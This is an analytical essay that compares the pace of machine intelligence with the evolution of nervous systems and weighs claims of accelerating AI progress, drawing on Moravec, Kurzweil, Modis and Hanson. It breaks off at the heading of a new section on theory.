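# The pace of machine intelligence compared with biological evolution, and whether AI progress is accelerating

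## The two histories and what "accelerating" means

Machine intelligence is the ability of computers and robots to do things that otherwise require a human or animal mind, such as playing chess, recognising a face or proving a theorem. Writers have long compared its development with the evolution of nervous systems, because evolution is the only other process known to have produced minds. Nervous systems existed for more than 500 million years before humans did, while electronic computers have existed for about 80 years. Writers who make the comparison often also claim that machines are gaining ability at an increasing rate. Testing either idea requires dates for both histories and a definition of acceleration.

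### The history of life

Westall (2025), in *What the earliest evidence for life tells us about the early evolution*, reports tenuous signs of life in rocks 3.8 to 3.7 billion years old and abundant signs from 3.5 billion years ago, by which time microbes had already diversified. The older signs are doubtful partly because meteorites brought carbon to the early Earth with much the same chemical signature as carbon from living things. Genetic evidence suggests that life began earlier. Moody, Álvarez-Carretero and colleagues (2024), in *The nature of the last universal common ancestor*, estimate that the last common ancestor of all cellular life lived about 4.2 billion years ago, within a range of 4.09 to 4.33 billion. They used a molecular clock, which converts genetic differences between living species into time with the help of fossils of known age. This ancestor already had around 2,600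 proteins, comparable to a modern bacterium, and lived among other microbes, so the first cells must be older.

The first nervous systems matter more for the comparison with machines, but researchers disagree about when they appeared. *In vivo replication of a fully functional nerve net* places the first neurons in the common ancestor of cnidarians (jellyfish, corals and their relatives) and bilaterians (animals with a left and a right side, from worms to people). *Ediacaran origin and Ediacaran-Cambrian diversification of Metazoa* (Carlisle, Yin and colleagues, 2024) dates the origin of the group containing both to 580 to 587 million years ago. *Re-evaluating molecular clock maximum age calibrations revives pre-Ediacaran divergence estimates for animals* (Lole Durbin, Anttila and colleagues, 2026) dates it to about 709 to 745 million years ago, depending on which of three rock formations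 is used to calibrate its molecular clock.

The gap comes mostly from one assumption. A molecular clock needs an upper limit, a date when the group had not yet evolved, and the only evidence for such a limit is rock that should contain the animals but doesn't. Carlisle and colleagues took their limit from the Weng'an deposit in China, which is about 587 million years old. Lole Durbin and colleagues then examined a Mongolian deposit with similar preservation and microfossils. It formed between about 550 and 526 million years ago, when animals certainly existed, but it contains no definite animals either. If rocks of this kind can lack fossils of animals that were alive at the time, Weng'an is weak evidence that animals had not yet evolved.

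The younger date is closer to the fossil evidence. The oldest unambiguous animal fossils are about 574 million years old, and the oldest cnidarian that Carlisle and colleagues accept is about 561 million. Budd (2015), in *Early animal evolution and the origins of nervous systems*, also argues for a late origin, towards the end of the Ediacaran period, which closed about 538 million years ago. Comb jellies also have neurons, but according to *Early transitions in the evolution of cognition*, it is unclear whether these share an origin with the neurons of other animals, so nervous systems may have evolved twice. The figure of more than 500 million years still holds, but the starting date is too uncertain to quote to within 100 million years.

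Later dates are more certain. The earliest known fossil vertebrates are about 518 million years old, and Lei, Zhang and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Four camera-type eyes in the earliest vertebrates from the Cambrian Period* that these animals already had eyes capable of forming images. Villmoare, Delezene and colleagues (2026) report *Homo* fossils from 2.78 and 2.59 million years ago in *New discoveries of Australopithecus and Homo from Ledi-Geraru, Ethiopia*, but anthropologists still argue over which early species belong in the genus (*Clades, Grades, and the Genus Problem*).

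Fossils from Jebel Irhoud in Morocco show that *Homo sapiens* was present in Africa more than 300,000 years ago, according to *Early hominins from Morocco basal to the Homo sapiens lineage* (Hublin, Lefèvre and colleagues, 2026). The oldest *Homo sapiens* fossils from eastern Africa are at least 233,000 years old, give or take 22,000, according to *Age of the oldest known Homo sapiens from eastern Africa*. The lineage goes back further, because genetic evidence puts the last common ancestor of living people, Neanderthals and Denisovans at 765,000 to 550,000 years ago.

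### The history of machines

Nine steps are enough for an outline.

| Year | Step |
|---|---|
| 1945 | Engineers at the University of Pennsylvania complete ENIAC, a general-purpose electronic computer that performs about 5,000 additions a second |
| 1956 | The Logic Theorist, a program by Allen Newell, Herbert Simon and Cliff Shaw, proves theorems from *Principia Mathematica*, a treatise on the logical basis of mathematics |
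| 1977 | A chess program from Northwestern University wins the Minnesota Open against strong amateurs |
| 1997 | IBM's Deep Blue beats the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in a six-game match |
| 2012 | AlexNet, a neural network (a program that learns from examples), wins the ImageNet contest in image recognition by a wide margin |
| 2016 | DeepMind's AlphaGo beats Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players of Go, by four games to one |
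| 2022 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT, a chatbot built on a language model, which is a neural network that learns to predict text |
| 2024 | OpenAI releases o1, an early reasoning model |
| 2026 | OpenAI begins to release GPT-6 Astra, and Anthropic launches Claude Opus 5.5 |

A reasoning model is a language model trained, largely by reinforcement learning (rewarding outputs that turn out well), to work through a problem at length before it answers. The systems in the last row are frontier models, among the most capable AI models of their time. AFP reported their arrival in *OpenAI Begins Rollout of New Powerful AI Model GPT-6 Astra* (September 2026), as did Reuters in *Anthropic unveils Claude Opus 5.5* (September 2026).

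Machines have not gained abilities in the same order as animals. Programs proved theorems within about eleven years of the first general-purpose electronic computer, but recognising everyday objects in photographs took until the 2010s, though animals could recognise objects long before there were people. In *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future*, Hans Moravec (1978), a robotics researcher then at Stanford University, reported that MIT's Mathlab system did symbolic algebra and calculus better in many ways than most people experienced in those fields, while visual inspection programs could manage tasks such as deciding whether a screw was on the end of a shaft. He attributed this imbalance to computers still being a hundred thousand to a million times too slow to match human nervous systems at the things people do naturally. Machines therefore improve at different rates in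 different abilities, even over the same years.

### How selection and engineering produce improvement

Offspring differ slightly from their parents because of mutation and the mixing of genes. Natural selection makes the genes of variants that leave more offspring more common in the next generation. Nobody plans the result, and every intermediate form has to survive and breed. Among animals, a useful change generally spreads only by descent, and each step takes at least one generation. In its 300,000 years, *Homo sapiens* has had about 12,000 generations of roughly 25 years each.

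Engineers design a change, test it and keep it if it works, and they can borrow ideas from any other machine. Modern AI models also improve through training. In each step, a computer runs the model on some examples, calculates how far the output was from the target, and slightly adjusts the model's internal numbers to reduce the error. A large model goes through a great many of these steps. Anyone with the trained model's file can then copy it, and the copy has everything the original learned, whereas children have to learn to read even if their parents already can.

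Moravec nevertheless thought the two processes were essentially the same. Both try large numbers of possibilities, select the best and combine successes from different lines. In both, the number of possible designs grows exponentially with the number of parts. A device of 20 parts with two options for each has 2^20, or about a million, possible combinations. If it is built as four subassemblies of five parts, each subassembly has only 2^5, or 32, combinations, so testing them all takes 128 trials, plus a few more to fit the pieces together. The result will probably be less efficient than the best possible design, but it can be found far sooner. Moravec argued that evolution had also worked this way, building cells from proteins and organs from cells.

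He attributed the difference in speed to people's ability to predict the outcome of simple situations before trying them and to exchange ideas on a massive scale. Better communication and greater wealth then allow more experiments, so the process reinforces itself. He concluded that civilisation was developing capabilities orders of magnitude faster than biological evolution. His account explains well why engineering should be faster, but it doesn't measure how much faster, because "capabilities" has no unit.

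### Rate, doubling time and acceleration

Several measures recur in the literature on AI. MIPS, or million instructions per second, is an older measure of computer speed that Moravec used in his later work. A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers, and a model's training compute is the total number of FLOPs used to train it. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks on which researchers score systems.

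The rate of progress is the change in such a quantity per unit of time. Doubling time is how long the quantity takes to double. Growth is exponential when the doubling time stays constant, which one can write as

Q(t) = Q₀ × 2^(t/T)

where Q₀ is the starting amount, t the time elapsed and T the doubling time. Acceleration is a rise in the rate of progress on a stated scale. For a quantity that grows exponentially, the stricter and more useful sense is a shortening of T.

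A quantity that starts at 100 and doubles every year gains 100 in the first year, 200 in the second and 400 in the third. Its growth is accelerating if measured by yearly gains, but the doubling time stays at 12 months. If the doublings instead took 12, 9 and 6 months, the growth rate would be rising too.

| Quantity | Month reached, every doubling taking 12 months | Month reached, doublings taking 12, 9 and 6 months |
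|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 0 |
| 200 | 12 | 12 |
| 400 | 24 | 21 |
| 800 | 36 | 27 |

When the doubling time shortens, the quantity reaches 800 nine months earlier, and by then its growth has risen from a factor of 2 a year to a factor of 4 a year. This is acceleration in the strict sense. On a logarithmic chart, where equal distances stand for equal multiples, the line would bend upwards rather than stay straight as it does with steady doubling.

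The choice of scale can also make progress appear to slow. If the best score on a benchmark goes from 50% to 90% to 98% in successive years, the yearly gain falls from 40 points to 8, which looks like a sharp slowdown. But the error rate goes from 50% to 10% to 2%, falling steadily to a fifth of its previous value each year. Both descriptions are correct, and we can't tell from the scores alone which one tracks ability. Even for measures with no ceiling, what counts as steady progress depends on the measure. It would mean a constant doubling time for a model's time horizon (the length of task it can complete), but a constant number of points a year on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a single score estimated from many benchmarks.

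### Three separate claims

People discussing AI progress often conflate three claims that each need their own evidence: that machine intelligence improves faster than biological intelligence evolved, that it improves faster now than it used to, and that this acceleration will continue.

The comparison with evolution is the easiest to support, at least roughly. Moravec's essay gives about a hundred neurons for most animals that stay fixed in one place and a hundred billion for animals near human intelligence. That is a factor of a billion, or about 30 doublings. The first nervous systems appeared 580 to 745 million years ago, so neuron counts doubled on average once every 19 to 25 million years. The number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years for decades, a pace known as Moore's law. That is around ten million times faster. Moravec later gave the same figure for the pace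 of machines relative to that of nervous systems.

This calculation compares numbers of parts, which are a poor measure of intelligence. Moravec himself noted that elephants have brains about five times the size of human ones. But the gap is so wide that the conclusion would hold even with a large error in the measure.

The conclusion is also about averages, so it doesn't show whether machines are speeding up. If the doubling time for transistors lengthened from two years to four, chips would improve at half their former pace and still outpace evolution by a factor of about five million. Showing that machines improve faster now than they used to requires measuring the same quantity in the same way over an earlier and a later period, each long enough to give a reliable doubling time.

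A speed-up that has already happened may also stop. In the worked example, each doubling took three months less than the one before. If that pattern continued, the fourth doubling would take three months and the fifth would take no time, which is impossible. Cutting each doubling time by a quarter instead (12 months, 9, 6.75 and so on) avoids a doubling time of zero but is still impossible, because the quantity would pass every finite limit before month 48. Doubling times can shorten for a while or settle at a lower level, but they can't keep shrinking in either of these ways indefinitely. A forecast of continued acceleration therefore has to include some account of what drives it and when that driver will stop working.

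Moravec's essay shows that one of these claims can be true when another is false. He held that technology develops much faster than life did, and he expected progress to speed up further progress as better programs helped to write better programs. He suggested that the million-fold gap in computing power could close in ten years and that machines might equal humans, perhaps by the next decade. Computers kept getting faster throughout the 1980s, but they did not reach human equivalence.

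## Chronologies that set machine history beside the fossil record

After his 1970s essay, Moravec spent another 25 years putting numbers and dates on the comparison between machines and animals. Other writers have drawn up longer chronologies that run from the origin of life or the universe to the present. In each case, the results depend largely on what the writer chose to count and over what period.

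### From the retina to the whole brain

Moravec needed a common measure for brains and computers, and he took it from the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. Biologists understand its wiring well, and roboticists had already written programs that do a similar job. According to Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, a million nerve fibres leave the retina, each carrying a signal about edges or movement in one small patch of the image, and the retina processes about ten images a second. A robot vision program needed about 100 instructions for one such detection. The retina's work is therefore worth

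1,000,000 points × 10 images a second × 100 instructions = 1 billion instructions a second, or 1,000 MIPS.

He estimated that the human brain has about 100,000 times the volume of the retina. Multiplying the retina's 1,000 MIPS by that ratio gives 100 million MIPS, or 10^14 instructions a second, for the whole brain.

Most of the uncertainty comes from the factor of 100,000, which assumes that a piece of brain does as much computing as a piece of retina of the same size. Moravec (2004) recalls in *Robot Predictions Evolution* that in the 1980s he scaled up by the number of neurons instead and got 10 trillion operations a second. He switched to volume because brain neurons tend to be much larger than retinal ones, and the estimate rose tenfold. With the neuron counts in his 1998 paper (100 million in the retina, 100 billion in the brain), the older method would give only 1 trillion, a hundredth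 of the figure he published.

Moravec offered two checks on his estimate of the brain's computing power. The first was that Deep Blue's specialised chess chips did the work of a 3-million-MIPS general-purpose computer, about a thirtieth of his estimate for the brain. He thought it plausible that Kasparov could apply about a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess, so their near-equal play seemed to support the estimate. But nobody had measured that fraction, and a tenth or a hundredth would have been about as easy to defend. The second check used memory. If each of the brain's 100 trillion synapses (the connections between neurons) stores one byte, the brain holds 100 million megabytes. Computers have generally had about one megabyte for each MIPS, which implies about 100 million MIPS for the brain, but the figure of one byte per synapse is a guess.

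Moravec's estimate allows 1,000 instructions a second per neuron, which he said was probably too few to simulate a real neuron. He was estimating the computing power that a very efficient program would need to reproduce what groups of about a thousand neurons do together.

Moravec's best evidence that computing power matters came from robot vision. A program needed 1 MIPS to track a white line, 10 MIPS to follow patches of grey, as smart bombs did, and 100 MIPS to follow a road. At 10,000 MIPS it could find objects in clutter. His examples stopped there, and he extrapolated the remaining factor of 10,000 to the human brain. He later called the whole conversion "a risky extrapolation that must serve until something better emerges".

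### Ten million to one

In *Robots, After All*, Moravec (2003) compared the pace of robotics with that of animal evolution. He dated the first animals with nervous systems to about 550 million years ago, and animals with brains as capable as a guppy's to perhaps 200 million years later. Robots had made similar progress in about 20 years, ten million times as fast. At that pace they would match the remaining 350 million years of human ancestry in 35 years, reaching human level in about 2038. He made this forecast conditional on evolutionary time being a rough guide to engineering difficulty, which can't be established from a chronology alone.

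Robots were matched to guppies by computing power, without any direct test of one against the other. A guppy's brain weighs about a hundredth of a gram, which by Moravec's conversion is equivalent to 500 to 1,000 MIPS, and research robots had reached 1,000 MIPS by then. The 20 years therefore measure how quickly robots got faster computers. That progress was very uneven. Research robots stayed at about 1 MIPS for decades because laboratories used falling prices to buy more computers rather than faster ones. After 1990, their computers passed 10 and 100 MIPS and reached 1,000. If we count instead from the early 1960s, when laboratories were already linking cameras and mechanical arms to computers, robots took about 40 years. The ratio then falls to five million, and the projected time remaining rises from 35 years to 70.

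The biological dates are just as flexible. In a caption to the article's chart, Moravec put the best robots of 2003 level with the first tiny vertebrates. If nervous systems appeared 580 to 745 million years ago and vertebrates about 518 million years ago, animals took 62 to 227 million years to reach that level, with another 518 million years before the present. The same arithmetic would give robots another 46 to 167 years.

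Three years earlier, Moravec (2000) reached the same ratio in *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind* by comparing the growth of nervous systems with that of memory in common large computers.

| Neurons | Years ago | Computer memory in bits | Year |
|---|---|---|---|
| A few hundred (wormlike animals) | 570 million | A few hundred | 1940 |
| 100,000 (earliest vertebrates) | 470 million | 100,000 | 1955 |
| A few million (amphibians) | 370 million | Millions | 1965 |
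| Several hundred million (small mammals) | 220 million | 100 million | 1985 |
| Several billion (early primates) | Under 65 million | Several billion | 1995 |
| 20 billion (apes) | 30 million | Tens of billions | 2000 |
| 100 billion (humans) | 0 | 100 billion | 2005 (expected) |

Computers gained about as much in a decade as nervous systems had in a hundred million years. Moravec acknowledged that matching one neuron to one bit was arbitrary, but correctly pointed out that a different match would shift one history relative to the other without changing either slope. His entry for 220 million years ago is a more serious problem. He set out to track the biggest nervous systems but entered small mammals, although he noted that the dinosaurs around them had several billion neurons. If dinosaurs replace those mammals, the record barely rises between them and the early primates, and the steady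 growth that makes the two histories look alike disappears for more than 100 million years.

In an essay for the website Edge, Moravec used mass instead. He estimated that the largest nervous systems had doubled in mass about every 15 million years, from a fraction of a microgram to several kilograms, and that machines were growing more complex ten million times as fast, doubling every 18 months. The economist Robin Hanson got a much slower rate for animals in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998). He combined estimates that the largest animal's mass doubled every 70 million years and relative brain size every 50 million, and concluded that the largest brains doubled about every 34 million. At that rate, the same machines would be growing 23 million times as fast as brains. The two estimates differ mainly because of the starting size they imply. Hanson's rate implies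 about 16 doublings since the Cambrian, a factor of 65,000, while Moravec's range is a factor of about ten billion.

Robert Freitas made a similar estimate long before these papers in *Xenology* (1979), a book on extraterrestrial life. He separated machines that people improve from machines that improve under the direction of an artificial intelligence. For the first kind, he compared a thousand years of tools, from the axe to the Saturn V rocket, with the 10 to 100 million years that evolution took to produce a similar gain in physical power. He also noted that breeders needed 300 years to produce a small horse resembling an ancestor from 30 million years ago. Both comparisons suggested that human-directed change is 10,000 to 100,000 times as fast as natural evolution.

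He suggested that machines under artificial direction would evolve one million to ten million times as fast as living things. He reasoned that computer memory had grown about ten-billionfold within a century, while brains had needed about a billion years for a similar rise. But he was comparing the combined memory of all computers on Earth, which grew partly because there were more computers, with a figure for a single brain. People were also still designing the computers, so this growth belonged to the group he had classed as slower.

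Freitas and Moravec arrived at similar numbers, but their agreement is weak support for either one. The electronic computer was about 60 years old when Moravec wrote, and nervous systems are about 600 million years old, a ratio of ten million. Any method that assumes the two histories cover the same amount of progress will give an answer close to that, even without measurements of brains or robots.

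### How Moravec's forecasts turned out

Unlike the ratio, Moravec's dates can be checked.

| Written | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 1978 | Computing power for human equivalence at about a million dollars within ten years | Wrong |
| Late 1970s | Enough power in a supercomputer within about 20 years, given funding like that of the weapons laboratories | Right by his estimate of the time, but he later raised the requirement |
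| 1991 | First general-purpose "universal" robots in 2000–2010 | Wrong |
| 1998 | Supercomputers more than powerful enough to match a brain within a decade | Right by his own measure |
| 1998 | Hardware for humanlike robots in cheap machines in the 2020s | Roughly right for speed, not for memory |
| 2000 | Universal robots perhaps by 2010 | Wrong |
| 2003 | Universal robots perhaps by 2020 | Wrong |

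Moravec based his 1978 forecast on the cost of an electronic switch, which had been falling tenfold every five years. He expected the new market for microprocessors to cut it a hundredfold in the next five years and tenfold in the five after that. A million dollars would then buy the equivalent of a million of the computers that AI laboratories used. But by his later figures, the computing power available at a given price doubled every 18 months in the 1980s, or grew about a hundredfold in a decade rather than the thousandfold he had expected. AI laboratories did not get the machines he had in mind either, and he recalled that theirs still ran at about 1 MIPS in the mid-1980s, although much more cheaply.

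His estimate of the computing power needed also rose. In 1974 he counted switching operations in the brain and got about a trillion a second, which colleagues considered horribly pessimistic. He thought an effort on the scale of the Apollo programme could build such a machine in ten years. In the 1980s he raised the requirement to 10 trillion and expected a $10,000 computer to meet it by 2020 or 2030. In the 1990s he raised it to 100 trillion but expected a $1,000 machine to meet it by about 2030, because prices were falling faster. His predicted date changed little after the mid-1980s because the faster fall in prices roughly offset the higher requirement.

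Whether the late-1970s forecast came true depends on the target used. The most powerful supercomputers of 1998 could do a few million MIPS, or several trillion instructions a second, which was above his 1974 estimate but far below the one he was using by 1998. By 2008, supercomputers had met the later target too, with IBM's Roadrunner passing 10^15 arithmetic operations a second that year.

Cheap hardware arrived close to his date. Nvidia launched the GeForce RTX 5090, a graphics card for home computers, in January 2025 at $1,999, and rates it at about 105 trillion operations a second. That matches his 100 trillion, though the card alone costs about twice his price. The comparison somewhat overstates the card's speed, because the rating is a peak that most programs don't reach and an arithmetic operation isn't quite the same as an instruction. Memory is much further behind. He estimated that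 a brain stores 100 million megabytes, and the card has 32,000, about 3,000 times less.

Whether 100 trillion operations a second is the right target remains unsettled. In his 2020 report for Open Philanthropy, *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, Joe Carlsmith gives 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP a second as a plausible range and judges 10^15 more likely than not to be enough. Moravec's figure is towards the lower end of that range. The range spans a factor of 10,000, or about 13 doublings, so even a perfect forecast of chip prices would leave the date uncertain by about 13 years if computing power doubles every year, and by about 27 if it doubles every two years.

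His forecasts for robots were much less accurate. Moravec (1991), in *The Universal Robot*, expected machines with the brainpower of a reptile to first be used in factories between 2000 and 2010. They would clean bathrooms, cook from fresh ingredients and assemble light machinery. Robots that learn would follow by 2020, robots that rehearse tasks in simulation by 2030, and robots that reason by 2040. In December 2000 he still thought universal robots might arrive by 2010, but less than three years later he said 2020. Robot vacuum cleaners that map a home went on sale, as he had expected, but in 2020 nobody sold a person-sized machine that an owner could program for almost any simple chore.

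Moravec thought a universal robot would need 10,000 MIPS. Ordinary laptops exceeded that well before 2020, but capable robots did not follow as quickly as he expected. His doctoral adviser John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, had held that existing computers were already sufficient and that the field lacked theoretical breakthroughs. McCarthy was surely wrong about the computers of the 1970s, which were far too slow for robots to see in real time, but the delay after 10,000 MIPS became cheap suggests that something besides hardware was also missing.

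In 1998, Moravec anticipated much of how developers now produce AI models. He expected large computers at the factory, perhaps a thousand times as powerful as any that could fit in a robot, to do the training, and manufacturers to copy the results into many smaller machines. On that account, when machines reach a given stage depends on the computing power available for training rather than on the computer inside the robot.

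### Milestone charts and the law of accelerating returns

The inventor and author Ray Kurzweil made the much broader claim that technological progress speeds itself up, continuing an acceleration that began with life. He calls this the "law of accelerating returns." *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) reports his forecasts that by 2029 an AI will be able to do everything a human can, and that by 2045 people will have multiplied their effective intelligence a billionfold by merging with machines. He calls this merger the Singularity. In 2010 he scored his past predictions as 86% accurate, but some independent assessors have put the figure much lower.

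In *Appendix L: Ray Kurzweil and the Singularity*, Bess reports Kurzweil's claim that at the rate of progress of the year 2000, all the achievements of the twentieth century would fit into 20 years. The next such advance would take 14 years and the one after that seven. Bess objects that this soon becomes absurd. It would if each period had to be half the length of the one before, because the periods would then add up to only 28 years. But Kurzweil's numbers are also close to ordinary exponential growth, which never reaches infinity. If the rate of progress doubles every ten years, successive advances of equal size take about 12.5, 6.6, 4.5 and 3.4 years. The claim still lacks a unit, since nobody can say how much progress the twentieth century contained.

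Kurzweil's main evidence is a chart called "Countdown to Singularity". It plots major events in the history of life and technology on two logarithmic axes, one for the time before the present and the other for the time until the next event. The points fall close to a straight line running down towards the present, so the gaps between events appear to shrink steadily over billions of years.

Much of the data came from Theodore Modis, a physicist who forecasts business and technology trends. According to *Ultimate Constraint and the Probability of Singularity*, Modis combined the lists of twelve sources with his own to produce a set of "canonical milestones". He generally dated each milestone by averaging the dates of a cluster of events. One list, from the biochemist Paul Boyer, had no dates, and most of the specialists covered only the period they studied. Kurzweil's chart draws on 15 lists,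 but they aren't independent, because one of them is Modis's average of 13 of the others.

Modis drew the opposite conclusion from the same history. Modis (2012), in *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*, argues that growth which looks exponential always turns out to be the early part of an S-curve. The usual formula is

X(t) = M / (1 + e^(−α(t − t₀)))

where M is the ceiling, t₀ the midpoint and α the steepness. The rate of growth depends on both how much growth has already happened and how much remains, so it peaks halfway and then falls. Early on, the curve is nearly identical to an exponential. By the time it has reached 13% of its ceiling, the two differ by 15%, which Modis takes as the point where one can tell them apart. American oil production is one of his examples. An exponential fits the cumulative total about as well as an S-curve up to 1951 and increasingly badly afterwards.

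Kurzweil accepts that individual technologies level off, but he argues that new ones replace them, as transistors replaced vacuum tubes, and that the combined trend will become an S-curve only after the Singularity. Modis answers that a series of S-curves follows a larger S-curve, which must also level off. Both could be right, and their disagreement is over how far away the ceiling is. This is difficult to settle because, as Modis's own mathematics shows, a curve well below its ceiling contains almost no information about where the ceiling is.

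In his examples, an S-curve fitted to world population since 1900 levels off during this century, while one fitted to population since the time of Christ levels off in the year 2700 at 1.75 trillion people, more than a hundred times the first curve's ceiling. In 2012 he expected internet use outside the United States and the European Union to level off at 33% within ten years. By 2024 the International Telecommunication Union counted about two thirds of all people as online.

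Modis has since tested the milestone trend in *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change*, which looks back after 20 years. An exponential trend would have required new milestones in 2008, 2015 and 2018, but he saw none. An S-curve puts the next one at around 2033. Unlike most milestone charts, this gives a forecast with dates. But Modis decided for himself that nothing after 2000 qualified, and someone else might include the deep-learning results of 2012 or the release of ChatGPT in 2022. He expects the 2033 milestone to be a cluster of achievements in AI, robotics and other fields, so it may be difficult to say when it has happened.

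### A straight line by construction

The computer scientist Jaron Lanier raised a more basic objection in *Postscript Re: Ray Kurzweil* (2000). He asked whether such trends predict anything or only connect arbitrarily chosen milestones. A simple example shows that the choice of milestones can by itself produce the trend.

In a hypothetical world, one notable event happens every year for a million years, so nothing ever speeds up. To fit the whole history on one page, a historian picks one event for each tenfold step back in time.

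| Years before present | Years until the next chosen event |
|---|---|
| 1,000,000 | 900,000 |
| 100,000 | 90,000 |
| 10,000 | 9,000 |
| 1,000 | 900 |
| 100 | 90 |

Each gap is exactly 90% of the age of the event that begins it. Although nothing in this world is accelerating, the points form a straight line on a chart with logarithmic scales and the gaps shrink ten thousandfold, solely because of how the historian chose the events.

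The example is also relevant to a more mathematical defence of Kurzweil's chart. *The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications* treats the Kurzweil and Modis series as a hyperbola, a curve that goes to infinity at a definite date. Following the researcher Alexander Panov, it plots the number of major transitions per year instead of the gap between them. In the imaginary world, the number of chosen events per year is 1 divided by the gap, or about 1.1 divided by the years remaining until the present. This is also a hyperbola, and it goes to infinity on the day the historian draws up the list. A close fit to a hyperbola is therefore not evidence of acceleration, because this kind of selection would also produce it.

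Real historians do something similar to following a tenfold rule, because they know more about recent events, consider them more important and want to bring the story up to the present. The nine-step outline of machine history, from ENIAC in 1945 to GPT-6 Astra in 2026, has gaps of 11, 21, 20, 15, 4, 6, 2 and 2 years. A writer in 2060 would probably keep only one or two of the last four steps, which would make the apparent acceleration less rapid.

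Defenders can point out that many lists compiled for different purposes show the same pattern, but compilers who share a preference for recent events will make the same error. A better argument is that some of the shrinking gaps must be real, because the fossil record has no hidden series of computers and people invented far more in the last two centuries than in the 200,000 years before. This is true, and selection doesn't rule out acceleration, but a milestone chart would look much the same with or without it. A fair test would have to fix in advance what counts as a milestone, apply the rule equally to every period, and allow for the many old events that left no trace. Hanson avoided most of these problems by measuring a quantity instead.

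### Hanson's growth modes

Hanson used world product, the value of everything people produce. For most of history he estimated it from population, assuming that people lived close to subsistence. His series has 54 points over two million years, and he described it as a sequence of periods in which the economy doubled at a steady rate. He prefers a version with three such periods, which he placed after the earlier growth of brains.

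| Mode | Doubling time | Speed relative to the previous mode |
|---|---|---|
| Largest brains | 34 million years | – |
| Hunting | 224,000 years | About 150 times |
| Farming | 909 years | About 250 times |
| Industry | 6.3 years | About 140 times |

On this view, history consists of long periods of steady exponential growth separated by a few jumps, rather than continuous acceleration. Hanson calculated that if another jump followed the same pattern, the economy would start to double every one to three weeks. The December 2000 version gives a doubling time measured in days, although Hanson (2000) says the data only "weakly" suggest this.

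The forecast depends heavily on how one joins the periods together. When Hanson added four exponentials instead, the fit was nearly as good, with an average error of 1.8% rather than 1.7%, but the next doubling time ranged from about two and a half weeks to four years. His preferred version also treats the industrial economy as still speeding up, from a doubling time of about 15 years towards one of 6.3 years. So far it hasn't done so. Open Philanthropy notes in a study of long-run growth that world output took 19 years to double between 2000 and 2019.

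The early data are also sparse. Hanson used estimates of about 10,000 people two million years ago and half a million around 750,000 BC. These two figures alone imply a doubling every 221,000 years, almost exactly his rate for the whole hunting period. In *Testing My Growth Model* he calls the data for the animal, forager and early farming eras "pretty poor". He also accepts that brain size isn't directly comparable with economic output, which leaves only two jumps in the same quantity to base a forecast on, from hunting to farming and from farming to industry.

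Other researchers think the economy accelerated continuously. *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* examines the economist Michael Kremer's 1993 hypothesis that the growth rate rose in proportion to the size of the economy until the twentieth century. Each doubling would then take half as long as the last, and output would become infinite at a definite date. Hanson's own fit of such a curve reached infinity in 2004 and had an average error of 10%. Choosing between steps and a smooth curve is difficult because historians inferred many of the ancient figures from assumptions about how populations grow. A 50% error in the estimate for the year 1 could create or remove the apparent speed-up after it.

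Hanson's approach is still better than lists of events. Anyone can check the quantity he uses against new data, as the doubling time since 2000 shows, and a sustained doubling time of a month would be obvious. His modes reasonably support the idea that growth sped up greatly with farming and again with industry. They do not measure machine intelligence, and they give no evidence that another jump has begun.

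### Why change looks faster over short periods

Another problem with comparing decades to geological ages is that evolution appears to go faster when biologists measure it over shorter periods. The palaeontologist Philip Gingerich drew attention to this pattern in the 1980s, and researchers have since found it in DNA, body size, the formation of new species and extinctions.

O'Meara and Beaulieu (2024), in *Noise leads to the perceived increase in evolutionary rates*, argue that most of this is a statistical artefact. A rate is an amount of change divided by time, and every measurement of change includes some error, so the same error produces a higher apparent rate over a shorter interval. Biologists often give rates in darwins, where one darwin is a change by a factor of e (about 2.718) per million years. A 1% error in measuring a bone looks like evolution at about 10,000 darwins if the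 two measurements are a year apart, but 0.01 darwins if they are a million years apart.

They tested this on five real datasets, including Gingerich's. They shuffled the amounts of change at random among the time intervals, which destroys any true relationship between the two, and recalculated the rates. The pattern hardly changed. In the largest dataset, with 5,886 observations, their model explained 86.9% of the variation in the real rates, and a version fitted to the shuffled data explained 85.6% on average.

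Measurement error can't explain Moravec's ratio, because research robots went from 1 MIPS to 1,000, and nobody mismeasures a computer's speed by a factor of a thousand. The lengths of the periods he compared matter more. Over long periods, change sometimes reverses or stops, which lowers the average rate, while a short period can fall entirely within a burst. Moravec divided a 20-year rate, taken mostly from a burst in the 1990s, by an average over 200 million years. His ratio therefore reflects both the difference between machines and animals and the difference between short and long measurement periods.

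*The Pace of Cultural Evolution* (Perreault, 2012) compares 573 rates of change in human technology from the archaeological record, such as changes in the width of projectile points and the thickness of pots, with 503 rates for animal bodies. Technology, like animal bodies, appeared to change faster over shorter periods, which explains at least part of why recent history seems so fast. To separate this effect from a real difference in pace, Perreault compared the two over equal intervals. Technology changed about 1.5 times as fast as animals over one year, and nearly six times as fast over 1,000 years (349 darwins against 61).

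Perreault's results give a rough idea of how Moravec's comparison would look over equal periods. By his formula, a typical animal trait changes by about 3% in 20 years and a typical technology by about 7%. The thousandfold rise in robots' computing power within 20 years is about 250 times the animal change on a logarithmic scale. This is only an illustration, because body size and computing speed are very different things and the computers were an exceptional case, but it lowers the ratio from ten million to a few hundred. It also suggests that most of the difference comes from something particular to computers, since typical technologies changed only two or three times as much as animals did.

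Moravec's defenders can fairly reply that evolution took hundreds of millions of years to get from the first nerve nets to fish, and that a measure of how long each process took should include the pauses. For that purpose, a ratio of ten million to one describes the past fairly, within the large errors in the dates. It is much less useful for predicting the next 35 years, because that means assuming machines will keep up the pace of a burst without the pauses that lower every long average.

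*Metazoan diversification characterized by elevated rates of evolution during the middle Ediacaran* finds that changes in animal form sped up to a peak near the start of the Cambrian, about 538 million years ago, and then slowed sharply. The pattern held under three competing sets of dates for early animals. It conflicts with Moravec's assumption that evolution had proceeded at a roughly steady rate. Extrapolating from the peak rate would have predicted later evolutionary changes much too early.

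## Theory: does the time evolution took measure how hard intelligence is to build?

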